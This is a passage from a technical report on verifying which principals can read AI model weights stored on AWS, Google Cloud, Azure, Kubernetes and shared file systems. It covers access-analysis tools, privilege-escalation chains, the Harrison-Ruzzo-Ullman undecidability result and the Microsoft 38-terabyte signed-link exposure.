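> allowed(*r*) and network = A and organisation ≠ 1 and organisation ≠ 2.

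Six queries reduce the five allowed classes to three findings: anyone on network A, anyone in organisation 2, and members of organisation 1 on network B.

Classes can also nest more deeply. A user belongs to an account, for example, so the method can stop at the account if the whole account has access and continue to individual users if not. This requires that if two classes for the same detail overlap, one contains the other.

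For the invented company's bucket policy, the findings are Inference, Copier and account 222. The method doesn't split account 222 because the policy doesn't mention any role inside it. The engineer's faulty policy allows an anonymous request, which has no PrincipalArn and so belongs to none of the classes for the three approved names. The search should therefore stop after one query and report that everybody has access. The engineer would see the mistake even without having thought to test whether strangers had access.

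### Coverage, irreducibility and minimality

Backes and colleagues prove that the method always produces a set of findings with three properties:

- Coverage: every request that the policy allows is in at least one finding.
- Irreducibility: every finding contains an allowed request that is in none of its narrower classes.
- Minimality: removing any finding would leave out some requests that the full set includes.

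In the example, the findings for network A and for organisation 2 don't cover the policy on their own, because they leave out organisation 1 on network B. A single finding that everybody has access would cover any policy, but it would be reducible. Adding a finding for organisation 1 on network A would break minimality, since the finding for network A already includes those requests.

A security claim depends on coverage, which means that every allowed request is in a finding. If every finding also lies within the approved set, then every allowed request is approved. Without coverage, the list might omit a role that a thief could use, and reviewing the list carefully would not reveal the omission. Failures of irreducibility or minimality mostly waste the reviewer's time.

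Even with coverage, a finding can include requests that the policy denies. The finding for organisation 2, for example, includes its members on network B, although the policy denies their requests. If the bucket's owner had approved organisation 2 everywhere except on network B, the policy would match the approval exactly, but the finding would still look too broad. When a finding goes beyond the approved set, the analyst can use the solver to search for a request in the finding that the policy allows but the owner hasn't approved. If there isn't one, the finding only overstates the access.

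### Results on real policies

Backes and colleagues picked 1,387 policies at random from those in use. They wanted difficult ones, so they discarded every policy with fewer than ten possible findings, which left 165. These ranged from 56 to 810 lines, with a median of 91.

The method took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all of these policies except one, which took 2,267 milliseconds. For the median policy, the number of queries was 22% of the number of possible findings, and only 15% of policies required a search of the whole space. The summaries were fairly compact, containing at most a fifth of the possible findings in 64% of cases and at most half in 85%.

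These ratios show that the method avoids a lot of work, but they are weaker evidence that people can review the results. If a policy had 1,000 possible findings, a fifth would still be 200. Backes and colleagues also could not compare their method with an existing one, because they were solving a new problem. A bucket that holds only weights should be easier to review, since its policy needs to name only a few principals.

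### IAM Access Analyzer

AWS launched the method on 2 December 2019 as part of IAM Access Analyzer. A customer chooses an account or organisation as the external analyser's zone of trust, and the analyser doesn't report access by anyone inside that zone.

That did not help a company worried about its own staff. AWS launched internal findings on 17 June 2025, according to Patel and Ivanou in *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer internal access*. The internal analyser checks permissions boundaries as well as identity, resource and organisation policies. AWS says each finding lists the permitted actions and their conditions.

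| | External analyser | Internal analyser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it reports | Principals outside the zone of trust | Users and roles inside the zone of trust |
| Resource types | 15, including buckets, encryption keys and roles | 6, including buckets but not keys or roles |
| Normal delay after a policy change | Up to about 30 minutes | Up to 24 hours |
| Price | Free | $9 per resource per month at launch |

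The six resource types the internal analyser covers are two kinds of storage bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and the tables and streams of Amazon's DynamoDB database. AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* explains that, for storage, it accepts only whole buckets, so the company can't check access to a single file or folder. If the weights share a bucket with training logs, the findings may also include everyone who can read the logs. Keeping the weights in their own bucket makes the list easier to review.

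### Choosing the zone of trust

According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, an external and an internal analyser with the same zone together show all possible access to a resource. The choice of zone still affects how much detail the company gets. If accounts 111 and 222 are the invented company's whole organisation, the findings about who can read the weights bucket should be:

| Zone of trust | External findings | Internal findings |
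| --- | --- | --- |
| Account 111 | Account 222 | Inference, Copier, Backup |
| Whole organisation | None | Inference, Copier, Backup, TrainJob, Eval |

When the zone is account 111, the findings don't show which roles in account 222 can read the bucket, so the internal analyser should cover the whole organisation. AWS allows only one such analyser per organisation.

However, internal findings list only users and roles that have access now. An administrator in account 222 could give Deploy access tomorrow, and today's list wouldn't include Deploy. An external analyser with account 111 as its zone reports the standing permission for account 222 that makes this possible. It costs nothing extra and also suits the encryption key, which needed the same zone.

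The root users of both accounts can also read the stored objects. AWS describes internal findings as covering IAM users and roles, and a root user is neither, so the company should probably add the root users to the list itself.

### Delays, price and regions

Some changes take longer than usual to appear in the external findings. AWS notes that a change to a resource control policy doesn't trigger a new scan, so the findings may not reflect it for up to 24 hours. The analyser checks the account-wide setting for Block Public Access only every six hours. After fixing a problem, the company can start a scan of the resource without waiting, to confirm that the external access has gone.

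The delays matter because copying a model can take much less than a day. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. An insider could add a permission, use it and remove it before the next scan. The external analyser wouldn't detect the download, since it doesn't read access logs. Both analysers are therefore better at finding permissions left in place than at catching a theft.

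Internal findings cost $9 a month per resource, and the price drew complaints. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, calculated in June 2025 that they would raise its own AWS bill from $504 a month to about $1,750, which implies roughly 140 resources. The price is a reasonable objection to monitoring everything, but an AI company with ten buckets of weights would pay $90 a month, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

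AWS divides its cloud into geographical Regions, and each analyser covers only the resources in its own Region. If the company keeps a copy of the weights in a second Region to serve customers there, it needs another pair of analysers in that Region. Without them, no finding will appear for that copy, even if its bucket is public.

Some parts of AWS have fewer features:

- AWS (2025) extended internal findings to GovCloud, its Regions for US government work, in July 2025.
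- In China, customers could not use a whole organisation as the zone for external findings until January 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon IAM Access Analyzer now supports organization-wide analyzers in Amazon Web Services* (2026).
- For the European Sovereign Cloud, AWS lists prices for external analysers and for analysers of unused permissions, but not for internal ones. Internal findings therefore don't seem to be available there.

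### What the analyser leaves out

The proof of coverage applies to the search method and the policy it receives, but the commercial product leaves some access out of its findings. An empty list therefore does not prove that no one has access.

The external analyser does not report access that bucket or key policies give to AWS service principals. A bucket policy can allow an AWS service to read objects, for instance to process or move them, so the company has to look for such entries itself and decide whether each service should have access to the weights.

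The analyser also can't look inside accounts that belong to somebody else. If the company lets a partner's account read the weights so that the partner can serve the model, the finding will identify the account, but not the people or programs in it that can use the permission. AWS says this is partly for privacy, since it doesn't know who owns the other account. It also argues that customers should know about possible access even if nobody can use it yet. Reporting possible access is safer for a weights bucket, because the partner's administrators can pass the permission on at any time.

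Access points cause a similar problem. An access point is a separate entrance to a bucket, with its own policy. If the access point belongs to another account, the analyser cannot read that policy. AWS says the analyser then assumes the widest possible access, so it reports the bucket as public when Block Public Access is off, and as shared with another account when it is on.

In other doubtful cases, too, the external analyser errs towards false alarms rather than missed access. It also considers only certain conditions, mainly those that an outsider can't directly influence. If an allow statement requires the user to be called Alice, ignoring that condition makes the finding broader, which can cause a false alarm but not a missed access.

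AWS sets two size limits on the analyser's internal findings. The analyser returns an error for any resource that more than 3,000 principals can access, and it produces no internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. A weights bucket that more than 3,000 principals can access needs much tighter policies, whatever the full list would show. The second limit could affect a large technology company even if its bucket is well protected, and the company would then need its own analyser for internal access.

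### Comparing the findings with the approved set

The comparison has to include the key, since an internal finding for the bucket doesn't show whether the role can decrypt. The company takes the list of principals that can decrypt from its separate check of the key policy and the grants. If both lists are complete, the principals to worry about are

> unapproved = (can read the bucket and can decrypt) minus the approved set.

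For the invented company this leaves nobody, but it should still deal with each difference between the bucket findings and the approved set:

| Role | Finding for the bucket | Can decrypt | Approved | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference, Copier, TrainJob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Archive the findings |
| Backup | Yes | No | No | Deny access in the bucket policy |
| Eval | Yes | No | No | Remove the permission from its identity policy |
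| KeyAdmin, Deploy | No | No | No | None |

Neither Backup nor Eval can decrypt the files, so the company loses nothing by removing their permission to read them. After that, a mistake in the key policy won't be enough to expose the weights to either one.

A finding for the bucket may come from a role that can only upload files or list their names, not read them. The company should check the actions in each finding and prioritise those with actions that return an object's contents, including GetObjectVersion. It should also look at any role that can change the bucket policy, even if that role can't currently read anything.

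Some findings are broader than the matching entry in the approved set. For example, the external finding for account 222 covers the whole account, but the company has approved only TrainJob. The company can fix this by replacing account 222 with TrainJob in the bucket policy. The analyser will then resolve the old finding and create a new one for TrainJob, which the company can archive. If the finding is for a partner's account, the company can likewise name a role there, but the partner still controls who can use it.

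The comparison can also reveal an approved role with no finding. Somebody may have removed the role's access, in which case the service that depends on it may soon fail. Or the analyser may have been unable to check the role, since it can return an error for one principal and normal findings for the rest. The company should look for an error before it removes the role from the list.

An approved role may have access it no longer needs. A third type of analyser reports roles that nobody has used for a chosen period, from one to 365 days. If nobody has used Copier for six months, the company has a good reason to remove it from the approved set and withdraw its permissions.

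AWS advises customers to work through the findings until none is active, so that any new one points to a recent change. Customers can write rules that archive matching findings automatically, but a rule that archived every finding for the weights bucket would also hide the finding that would appear if Deploy gained access. The company should instead archive the three approved roles' findings individually and have AWS send a notification when a new finding appears.

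Archived findings remain available, so the company can test the analyser by checking that Inference, Copier and TrainJob are among the bucket's internal findings, active or archived. All three should always be there. If one is missing, the company has either changed a policy or lost part of its monitoring, and until it knows which, it shouldn't take the absence of other names as evidence that they lack access.

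## Finding who can take on an approved role or change the policies

AWS's internal findings can show that TrainJob has access to the weights bucket, but not who can run something as TrainJob, because AWS counts only users and roles as principals. The findings also leave out Deploy, which has no permission to read the bucket. But if Deploy is allowed to take on TrainJob to launch training software, anyone who controls Deploy can get the weights in two steps.

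### How access spreads

In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations for ones that can pass permissions from one identity to another, and found 219 patterns. In 149 of them, one identity uses a cloud service to change what another may do. Another 42 involve running code under another identity. The other 28 involve requesting more permissions directly, inheriting them (for example, by joining a group), or creating or resetting someone else's credentials. These figures don't show how often each pattern occurs, but they suggest that a company needs to look well beyond the list of who may take on each role.

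Taking on a role is the simplest route. Within one account, the rule for who can do this is the same as the rule for who can access an encryption key, except that the role's trust policy replaces the key policy.

Roles can also form chains. A principal that takes on Deploy can use Deploy's permissions to take on TrainJob, even if TrainJob's trust policy doesn't mention that principal.

People can also use an approved role through a machine or job, which gets its permissions from a role that somebody attaches to it. An engineer who is allowed to start a job and attach TrainJob to it can run any code as TrainJob without taking on the role directly. AWS requires a separate permission for attaching a role, which helps the company find these engineers. But somebody who can log in to a running machine, or change the code it runs, doesn't need that permission because the machine already has its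 role.

Hu and Khurshid trace the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One to a machine's role. The attacker used that role to take on another one with access to storage, and exposed the records of more than 100 million customers.

A trust policy can also accept identities from outside the cloud. Employees may sign in through a separate identity provider, and a build system, which tests and releases code, may sign in by its own method. The outside system issues a signed token that identifies the person or code repository behind the request. The cloud checks the token and returns temporary credentials for the role. Anyone who can change the code in an accepted repository may therefore be able to act as the role.

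Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a breach of this kind, in which attackers started with a compromised software package and gained full administrator permissions in AWS in less than 72 hours. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* reports that the attackers used a stolen access token to get into the organisation's GitHub repositories, then used the trust between GitHub and the cloud to get temporary credentials. The role behind those credentials had permissions broad enough for the attackers to create administrator rights.

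Finally, a principal may be able to edit the policies themselves. KeyAdmin can change who may decrypt, and others may be able to edit bucket policies, identity policies or trust policies. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example in which an administrator is allowed to change any role in one department except their own. A bucket policy explicitly denies access to everyone outside another department. The administrator can still reach the bucket's files by creating a more powerful role, taking it on and deleting the bucket policy.

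A deny statement therefore doesn't protect the weights from somebody who can delete the statement. If the company adds a deny statement to the bucket policy to block Backup, it also has to check who can edit that policy.

### What the solver can settle

Taking on a role and editing a policy are requests to the cloud, so a solver can check whether the policies allow them. It can't be used to find out who has a password, who can log in to a machine or who can change a repository.

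| Step | Question for the solver | Records the company needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking on a role | Do the policies allow this principal to take it on? | Who can sign in as that principal |
| Attaching a role to a machine or job | May this principal start the job and attach the role? | Who can log in to the machine or change its code |
| Signing in from outside | Which outside identities does the trust policy accept? | Who belongs to each group at the identity provider; who can change each repository |
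| Editing policies | Which policies may this principal edit? | Who can make or approve changes through the company's own tools |

For outside sign-in, the company needs both kinds of answer. Suppose Deploy's trust policy should accept tokens only from the repository "company/deploy", but somebody wrote "company/deploy\*". A solver would return "company/deploy-test" as a witness. Whether this matters depends on who can change the test repository, which only the code host's records show.

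Shevrin and Margalit assume that machine logins are always possible, because network rules and login keys lie outside the policies. With this assumption the analysis never misses anyone, but in the invented company it would list every employee as able to act as Inference. The company can get a useful answer only by adding its login records to the analysis.

Once the individual steps are known, a graph search can find the chains they form. Each identity is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one identity to another if the first can act as the second. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) uses the same two stages for networked devices such as smart locks and light bulbs. A solver determines which devices can send messages to which, and a graph search then finds the chains. Checking each device's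 permissions separately could miss a chain in which each message is harmless on its own.

### Repeating the search until it adds nobody

The set of people and principals that can reach the weights is called the reachable set. The company can build it up in rounds:

> *R*₀ = every principal that can read and decrypt the weights now
>
> *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ plus every person or principal that can act as a member of *R*ₖ, or change the policies to give itself access

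The search ends when a round adds no new people or principals. This must happen because the company has a finite number of them and every earlier round adds at least one. Mathematicians call the resulting set a closure.

In the invented company, *R*₀ contains Inference, Copier and TrainJob. The company's records add four groups of engineers with no members in common:

| Way to reach the weights | Where the company finds the names | People |
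| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter a machine that runs as Inference | Login rules for the machines | 12 |
| Use Copier | Group list at the identity provider | 3 |
| Submit a training job that runs as TrainJob | User list of the job scheduler | 25 |
| Change the code that runs as Deploy, which may take on TrainJob | Code repository | 40 |
| Total | | 80 |

The first round adds Deploy and the 40 engineers who can use one of the three approved roles. The second adds another 40 engineers, who can change Deploy's code, and the third adds nobody. The approved set still has three roles, but 80 people can get the weights, which is four times RAND's limit of 20 people who can make copies.

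Half of them depend on a single permission, which lets Deploy take on TrainJob. If the company removes that permission, the number falls to 40. Ending logins to the inference machines would reduce it to 28. If training jobs could then run only code that a second person had approved, just the three users of Copier could still act alone.

The company could instead leave Deploy's permission in place and require two of its engineers to approve each code change. None of those 40 could then act alone, but they form

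> 40 × 39 / 2 = 780

pairs that could. Taking the permission away is safer if Deploy can do its job without it.

The count of 80 people is based on the assumptions that nobody has everyday administrator rights in either account and that the company keeps the root users' credentials locked away for emergencies. An administrator in account 222 who could edit TrainJob's trust policy would be the 81st person, and so would someone who could get the emergency credentials without anyone else's help.

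Starting from the approved roles also requires far fewer queries. With 10,000 users and roles, there are about 100 million pairs in which one might be able to take on the other. Checking them one at a time would take about seven months at the median speed that Barnett and colleagues measured for combined policies. Checking only who can take on Inference, Copier, TrainJob or Deploy would take 40,000 queries, or about two hours.

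### People who could act together

This search can miss people who combine roles. For example, KeyAdmin can change the key policy but can't read the bucket, and Backup can read the bucket but can't decrypt. An engineer who could use both roles could get the weights, but the search would miss that engineer because it looks only for people who can act as a member of the reachable set, and neither role is in that set.

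To find such cases, the analyst can search forwards from a chosen group of identities:

1. Add every role that any identity in the group can take on.
2. Apply every policy change that any identity in the group can make.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.
4. Check whether any one identity in the group can both read and decrypt.

The last step looks for one identity with both permissions because, as with the two insiders, splitting them between identities doesn't work.

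Suppose four people can use KeyAdmin and six others operate Backup, with none of the ten among the 80. Starting from KeyAdmin alone or Backup alone, the search finds no access. Starting from both, it finds that KeyAdmin can add Backup to the key policy and that Backup can then download the weights. Any of the four can work with any of the six, so there are

> 4 × 6 = 24

such pairs. An outside thief with stolen credentials for one person from each group could do the same.

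These pairs are a reason for the company to finish the clean-up that its bucket findings showed was needed. Denying Backup access in the bucket policy would remove all 24 pairs, provided that neither role can edit that policy. This also assumes that the company has already removed Eval's permission to read the bucket. If it hasn't, KeyAdmin could give itself the right to create grants, and a grant for Eval would open the same route.

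Shevrin and Margalit's method can also start from several compromised principals working together. A small company can check every pair, but 10,000 identities make about 50 million pairs, and even more groups of three or more. It is more practical to start with the roles that have half of what a thief needs: permission to read, permission to decrypt, or the power to edit a relevant policy.

### Why no method works for every system

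In computer science, the safety question is whether somebody could eventually gain a permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that this question is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every access control system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" represents a system as a table. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a user or program, and each column to an object, such as a file. Each cell lists that subject's rights over that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, and if they are, it adds or removes rights or creates or deletes subjects and objects. The system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't have it before.

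The proof shows that such a table can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands change these rights exactly as the machine would change its tape. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

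One right stands for the Turing machine's final state, so it appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right might appear could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved no algorithm can do.

The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can design a grammar and prove that it isn't.

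Some restrictions make the question decidable:

- If no command can create subjects or objects, the table has only finitely many possible states, and an algorithm can search them all. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, like comparing two policies with wildcards.
- If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm exists, but Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a proof about how hard this case is, which had wrongly assumed that removing rights makes no difference.
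- Some particular designs are much easier. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* cites a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Banning the removal of rights doesn't by itself make the question decidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

Harrison and colleagues also explain that an analyst should first leave out trusted subjects, because an owner can always give access away and including the owner makes the answer trivially "unsafe". The invented company likewise leaves out the emergency credentials, but it should keep a list of everyone it excludes.

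### Why overstating access helps

A cloud service doesn't clearly fall into one of the easy classes, because principals can create new roles and anyone allowed to edit a policy can write unlimited different versions of it. An analyser can avoid searching through them all by overestimating what principals can do.

Shevrin and Margalit assume that anyone who can edit a policy will make it as permissive as possible, so their model needs only three versions of each policy: the original, a fully permissive one and a deleted one. The model also has a fixed number of places for roles that an attacker might create. A simpler approach is to treat anyone who can create a role and choose its permissions as already having every permission they could give it, so the search needs no new roles.

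It also helps to assume that nobody loses access during the search. This isn't always true in AWS, because attaching a policy can give a principal one permission and deny it another, as Shevrin and Margalit point out. A search that ignores such losses may report a chain that fails halfway, but it won't miss one that works. If the list of identities is fixed and permissions can only grow, the search has to stop. Hu and Khurshid's tool relies on this and runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the configuration's size.

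If an overstated reachable set leaves somebody out, that person can't get the weights by any route in the analysis. This rules out all access only if the list of routes is complete, and AWS keeps adding operations. The analysis should keep any limits that a person can't change. For example, somebody who can edit an identity policy in account 222 still can't override an organisation policy, so treating them as able to do anything would cause unnecessary false alarms.

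When Shevrin and Margalit's tool doesn't recognise a condition, it treats the condition as met in an allow statement and unmet in a deny statement. Both choices can only add to the access that the tool reports.

### Results from current tools

Amazon runs this kind of analysis on its own services before launching them. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes the tool, Security Invariants. Zelkova determines whether one resource can access another, and a separate program, Apache Jena, follows the connections.

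In one of their examples, a role can take on a second role, which can take on a third, and the third can attach policies to the first. The first role can therefore give itself administrator permissions, although no single policy allows it to edit its own permissions.

Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. Service teams marked 7% of its findings as not useful, mostly because other controls already dealt with the problem, and only 0.1% were errors by the tool. These figures cover all its checks, including simple ones for missing logs or encryption, so they don't show how accurately it follows chains of roles. Xu and colleagues also don't report how many problems it misses, which matters more for protecting weights.

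Hu and Khurshid did measure missed cases. They compared their tool, TAC, with three publicly available ones on configurations that each contained a known way to gain extra permissions:

| Tool | Missed in 500 generated cases | Missed in 31 public test cases | Missed in 2 real companies' cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 2 |

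PMapper follows chains of users and roles but doesn't cover running code under another identity, so it could miss the 40 engineers who can change Deploy's code. Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for a short list of known patterns. Both real cases needed at least five steps. TAC analysed the larger one, which had 251 identities and 2,826 permissions, within 40 seconds.

The comparison is stronger evidence that the older tools miss a lot than that TAC, despite its perfect score, misses nothing. Hu and Khurshid used AWS's documentation both to write TAC's patterns and to generate the 500 cases, so a route missing from the documentation would probably be missing from both. Two real configurations are also too few to estimate how often TAC would fail elsewhere.

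Shevrin and Margalit tested their method on data from a large financial institution with about 100 accounts. On a laptop, it found chains of up to five steps within single accounts in less than 40 seconds. Finding a two-step chain across 80 accounts took six and a half minutes. The tool can search for every principal that could reach a chosen target, without the user having to name a suspect, so an AI company could use it to list who can reach the weights.

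The institution's security team asked the tool 141 questions about who could reach particular data, and it found at least one path for 99 of them. About 60% of the paths had only one step, meaning the principal already had access, and some of these principals were supposed to have it. Shevrin and Margalit estimated that about half of the findings needed fixing. In one case, somebody had copied a policy from another account without changing the account number, so a statement that should have denied access to a role had no effect.

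For the other 42 questions, the tool found no path within ten steps. This doesn't rule out longer paths, because Shevrin and Margalit left out the part of the algorithm that can do so. To support a claim about who can read the weights, the company should use a search that continues until another step adds nobody new.

A company that wants an outside auditor to check its reachable set may not want to hand over its full configuration. Hu and Khurshid built a second version of TAC for this situation. The company chooses which identities to disclose, under anonymous labels, and can refuse to answer the tool's queries about whether particular identities have particular permissions. With up to 100 queries per case, this version missed 27% of the generated cases. An auditor could use it to find problems, but would need the full configuration to conclude that nobody else can reach the weights.

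## Covering copies on other clouds, clusters and internal gateways

So far the invented company has kept its weights in one Amazon bucket. If it stores copies elsewhere, its claim about the approved set has to hold there too, because a thief needs only one copy.

### Which developers use several clouds

At least two leading developers use more than one cloud provider. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) named Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as its cloud partners. When it announced the AWS partnership, OpenAI said its machines there were meant both for answering ChatGPT users and for training new models. Anthropic (2026) trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and offers the models to customers through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

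Every provider that runs a model has at least a temporary copy of its weights in its data centres. The announcements don't explain where the weight files are or who controls the accounts that hold them.

This matters most when a cloud provider sells the model to its own customers. In October 2026, Google Cloud began offering OpenAI's models to selected businesses. If Google keeps the model files in its own accounts, OpenAI may be unable to read their access policies and would have to rely on a contract or on Google's own checks. Confidential computing would reduce that reliance, but Google only plans to add it, according to *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026).

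### Inherited permissions on Google Cloud

Suppose Copier puts a copy of the weights in a Google Cloud bucket so the company can serve customers there. The analyst can translate strings and conditions into formulas much as they would for AWS, but Google combines its policies differently.

Google arranges resources in a tree, with the organisation at the top, then optional folders, then projects, then resources such as buckets. A policy at any level gives members a set of permissions, sometimes on a condition. A member can be a person, a group or a service account, which is an identity for a program. Google calls a set of permissions a "role", but it isn't an identity like TrainJob, so "permission set" is a clearer name.

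Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023), in *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, worked out a formal version of the rule from Google's public documentation. The policy in force on a resource is the union of its own policy and all those it inherits from above:

> granted(*r*) = a policy on the bucket, its project, a folder above it or the organisation grants *r*

On AWS, an organisation-level policy can only take access away, whereas on Google Cloud it can also grant access. If a Google Cloud bucket's own policy names a single service account, but an administrator once let 15 data analysts read everything in the folder above it, the analysts can read the weights too. Making the bucket's policy stricter doesn't help, because it can't remove access granted at a higher level.

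Access can also change without anyone editing a policy. If an administrator moves the project to another folder, the bucket loses the permissions it inherited from the old folder and gains those of the new one. Google may also change the contents of the ready-made permission sets it maintains. The analyst therefore has to give the solver the current tree and the current contents of each set.

To exclude the analysts without changing the folder's policy, the company can write a deny policy. Google keeps these separate from the policies that grant access, and they override any grant:

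> allowed(*r*) = granted(*r*) and (no deny policy that applies matches *r*)

Gouglidis and colleagues don't model deny policies. Leaving them out can only cause false alarms.

Their study used a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, and tested it on three examples from Google's documentation. In one, a data specialist may manage all the files in a project and three colleagues may only upload files. The bucket has no policy of its own, so all four inherit their access. The model checker correctly found that the colleagues couldn't delete files. This shows that an outsider can reconstruct Google's rule well enough to analyse it. However, the examples involve only a few people and no conditions, so they give little evidence of how the method would handle a large company's policies.

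For copies on Google Cloud and Azure, the company can't reuse the part of its AWS proof that depends on the encryption key. On AWS, the reader needs permission to decrypt, but on the other two clouds the storage service normally decrypts files under its own identity, even if the customer manages the key. A role like Backup, which can read the bucket but not use the key, would therefore get usable weights. For these copies, the company has to prove that only approved principals can read the files.

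### Wildcards in Azure's permission sets

On Azure, a role assignment gives a principal a set of permissions within a scope, which can be as wide as a group of subscriptions or as narrow as one resource. Permissions pass down from wider scopes to narrower ones, as on Google Cloud.

Each permission set lists actions and exclusions, and both lists can contain wildcards. For a single assignment, the result is

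> permitted actions = (everything the action patterns match) minus (everything the exclusion patterns match)

An exclusion is weaker than a deny statement because it affects only its own permission set. If one assignment excludes an action and another includes it, the principal can perform the action. An analyser that treated exclusions as denials would miss that access.

*Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (Parisel, 2025) describes Belshazaar, a program that replaces each wildcard with the full list of actions it matches. The program doesn't need a solver because Microsoft publishes a finite catalogue of actions, which included 15,481 for managing resources in June 2025.

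Parisel then searched for wildcards that match more actions than they appear to. For each action, the program generated 40 patterns and refined them over ten rounds, favouring those that matched the most unrelated actions. For about half of the actions, it found a pattern that also matched an action from a different Azure service. For example, "Microsoft.Aut\*s/delete" covers both deleting certain administrators and deleting certificates from an automation service.

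The result shows how much damage a badly placed wildcard could do, but not how often administrators write such patterns, because the program was looking for the worst ones. Parisel also notes that an existing wildcard can cover more actions when Microsoft adds new ones, so the company should expand its patterns into individual actions again whenever the catalogue changes.

Belshazaar's catalogue doesn't include the actions for reading a file's contents, which Azure lists separately. It is still relevant to model weights, because one of the management actions returns a storage account's keys, and anyone with the keys can read every file in the account. A permission set containing "Microsoft.Storage/\*/action" includes that action, although the pattern doesn't refer to keys or reading.

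### Signed links and the 38-terabyte exposure

A storage key works outside Azure's role assignments. Somebody who has the key can also use it to sign a link, called a shared access signature, that gives access to whoever holds the link. Microsoft (2023) and the security company Wiz describe how these differ from a role assignment:

| Way in | What it opens | Can the company list everyone who has it? | How to withdraw it |
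| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role assignment | The permitted actions within its scope | Yes, if it also lists the members of groups | Delete the assignment |
| Storage key | The whole storage account | No | Replace the key |
| Link signed with the key | Anything from one file to the whole account | No | Replace the key, which also cancels all other links signed with it |

The company can cancel some links without replacing the key, but only if it tied them to a stored policy on the container beforehand. The full condition for reading a file is therefore

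> can read = (a role assignment allows it) or (the request carries the key) or (the request carries a valid signed link)

An analysis of role assignments covers only the first part. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes what can happen as a result. The researchers had published image-recognition models on GitHub with a signed download link, but the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. This data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

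The link first appeared in July 2020. It was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz found the link and reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. According to Microsoft, it exposed no customer data. The link also let people change files, and the models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have altered the models to infect the computers of anyone who downloaded them.

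The account looked private throughout. A solver could have correctly proved that no role assignment gave an outsider access, even while anyone on the internet could download the files. A better analyser could not have found the missing permission in Azure either, because the user's browser signs this kind of link with the key and Azure has no record that the link was created. Microsoft's scanner did find the link on GitHub, but its report was wrongly marked as a false positive.

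The company can close this gap by making the last two parts of the condition impossible. Wiz suggests turning off signed links for each storage account, or blocking everyone from fetching the keys and then replacing the keys. If the company replaced the keys first, somebody could fetch the new ones before the block took effect. A solver or a program like Belshazaar can then check that no role assignment lets anyone fetch the keys or undo the restriction.

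Azure also has links that a user signs with temporary credentials instead of the account's key. These last at most seven days and depend on the user's own permissions. Amazon's authorization engine similarly treats a request that uses a signed link as coming from the principal who signed the link. A policy proof therefore covers these links, but it can't show who has received one.

### Jobs in container clusters

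Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of machines. The programs are packaged in containers, which run in units called pods. Each pod has a service account, and a cloud provider can let that account take on a cloud role. The invented company could serve its model from pods whose service account can take on the Inference role.

The solver can check which service accounts Inference's trust policy accepts, but not who can use them, because that depends on the cluster's own permissions. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can normally choose any service account there. Kubernetes has no equivalent of the separate permission that AWS requires for attaching a role to a machine.

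Suppose the company runs its monitoring software in the same namespace as its model and lets nine monitoring engineers start jobs there. Any of the nine can start a job under the model's service account and copy the weights, even though they appear in neither the trust policy nor the bucket policy. Moving the monitoring software to another namespace fixes this.

To find everyone with this kind of access, the analyst has to include people who can:

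- create a pod, directly or through a job or another object that creates pods
- run commands in an existing pod
- request a token for the service account
- change the cluster's permissions or administer its machines.

Kubernetes permissions can only grant access, not deny it, so combining them is simple. The results become new arrows leading from people to Inference in the graph of who can act as whom.

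### Ordinary file permissions

Training jobs often read and save weights on a file system that many machines share. Once a job has decrypted the weights and saved them there, the bucket and key policies no longer protect that copy. The file system usually has simpler rules, with separate permissions for a file's owner, the members of one group and everybody else:

> can read = (is an administrator) or (may pass through every folder above the file and has read permission on it)

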